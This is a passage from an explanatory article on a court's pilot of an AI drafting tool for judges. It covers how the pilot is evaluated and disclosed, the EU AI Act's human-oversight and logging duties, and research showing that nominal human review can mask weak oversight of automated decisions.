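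The court has said little about how it is evaluating the tool. A spokesperson told CalMatters that testing uses motions the court has already decided, separately from live cases. This protects the parties and lets the court compare the tool's draft with an actual ruling. But a past ruling is an unreliable benchmark if the judge rushed it, and a test on decided motions can't show how carefully a judge would check a draft in a live case.

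Officials would not describe in detail the criteria they will use to decide whether the tool can safely expand to criminal and family cases. The contract allows testing on live cases, and the court refused to say whether plaintiffs know it is testing the tool on their cases. The company says it tests for accuracy and bias but had not published any results when CalMatters reported on the pilot in May 2026.

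Parties may never find out that a judge used the tool. Under the court's policy, judges must disclose AI use only when AI wrote the entire document, so a judge who edits each draft, as the pilot requires, would presumably never have to disclose it. Opposing lawyers found the errors in Mississippi and New Jersey without being told about AI, but a party who knew that AI had drafted a ruling would have more reason to check it.

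It is somewhat unclear whether judges in the pilot have started using the tool. The Los Angeles Times reported a month after the launch that they had, but the court's spokesperson said in May that the court was still "several months, if not years, away from implementing this type of tool". The contract would also allow the court to use the tool for criminal motions to suppress evidence and motions by convicted people who want their case reopened, but the court says it isn't using the tool in criminal cases.

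The court could publish how many drafts the judges received, how many important errors they corrected, and how many more the independent reviewers found afterwards. These figures would answer many of the questions about review without revealing anything about individual cases. Over a year, the court could see whether the six judges start to miss more errors, though it couldn't predict from so few how other judges would behave.

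### What the EU's AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classifies AI tools that help judges research facts and law, or apply the law to a case, as high-risk. That category also includes some tools that prosecutors use, such as those that assess the reliability of evidence. It excludes purely administrative tools, such as software that removes names from published rulings.

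Article 14 requires that the people who oversee a high-risk tool be able to understand its limits, interpret its output and decide not to follow it. The supplier must also provide the tool in a way that enables them to stay aware that they may over-rely on it, a tendency the article calls automation bias. Another article requires the organisation using the tool to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

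These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an EU amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses like these (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

Article 14 does not set a minimum for the share of errors that reviewers must catch, or require courts to measure that share. A court could train its judges on automation bias, give them an override button and still not know whether they catch the tool's mistakes.

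The Act's rules on records could help with an audit. Organisations that use high-risk tools must keep any automatically generated logs under their control for at least six months. But these logs may not show which sources a judge opened, and a court that wants to compare the first month with the twelfth would have to keep its records for longer than the minimum.

### Why public trust is a poor guide

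*Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the public would not notice if human review became a formality. In two experiments, 7,651 participants evaluated sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions made by a human, by an algorithm, or by a human who had reviewed an algorithm's recommendation.

People generally see machine decisions as less fair than those of human judges. Adding a human reviewer eliminated that gap, even when the reviewer checked very little. The gap closed completely among white and conservative participants but only partly among black liberals. Chen and colleagues warn of "human-washing", in which nominal human oversight makes a flawed automated process seem legitimate.

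These results are a good reason not to use satisfaction surveys or a lack of complaints as evidence of careful review. If people respond mainly to the presence of a human, a court could score just as well after its judges stopped reading the files. However, the results concern perceptions of fairness, and someone who has just lost a case might look harder at how the judge reached the decision.
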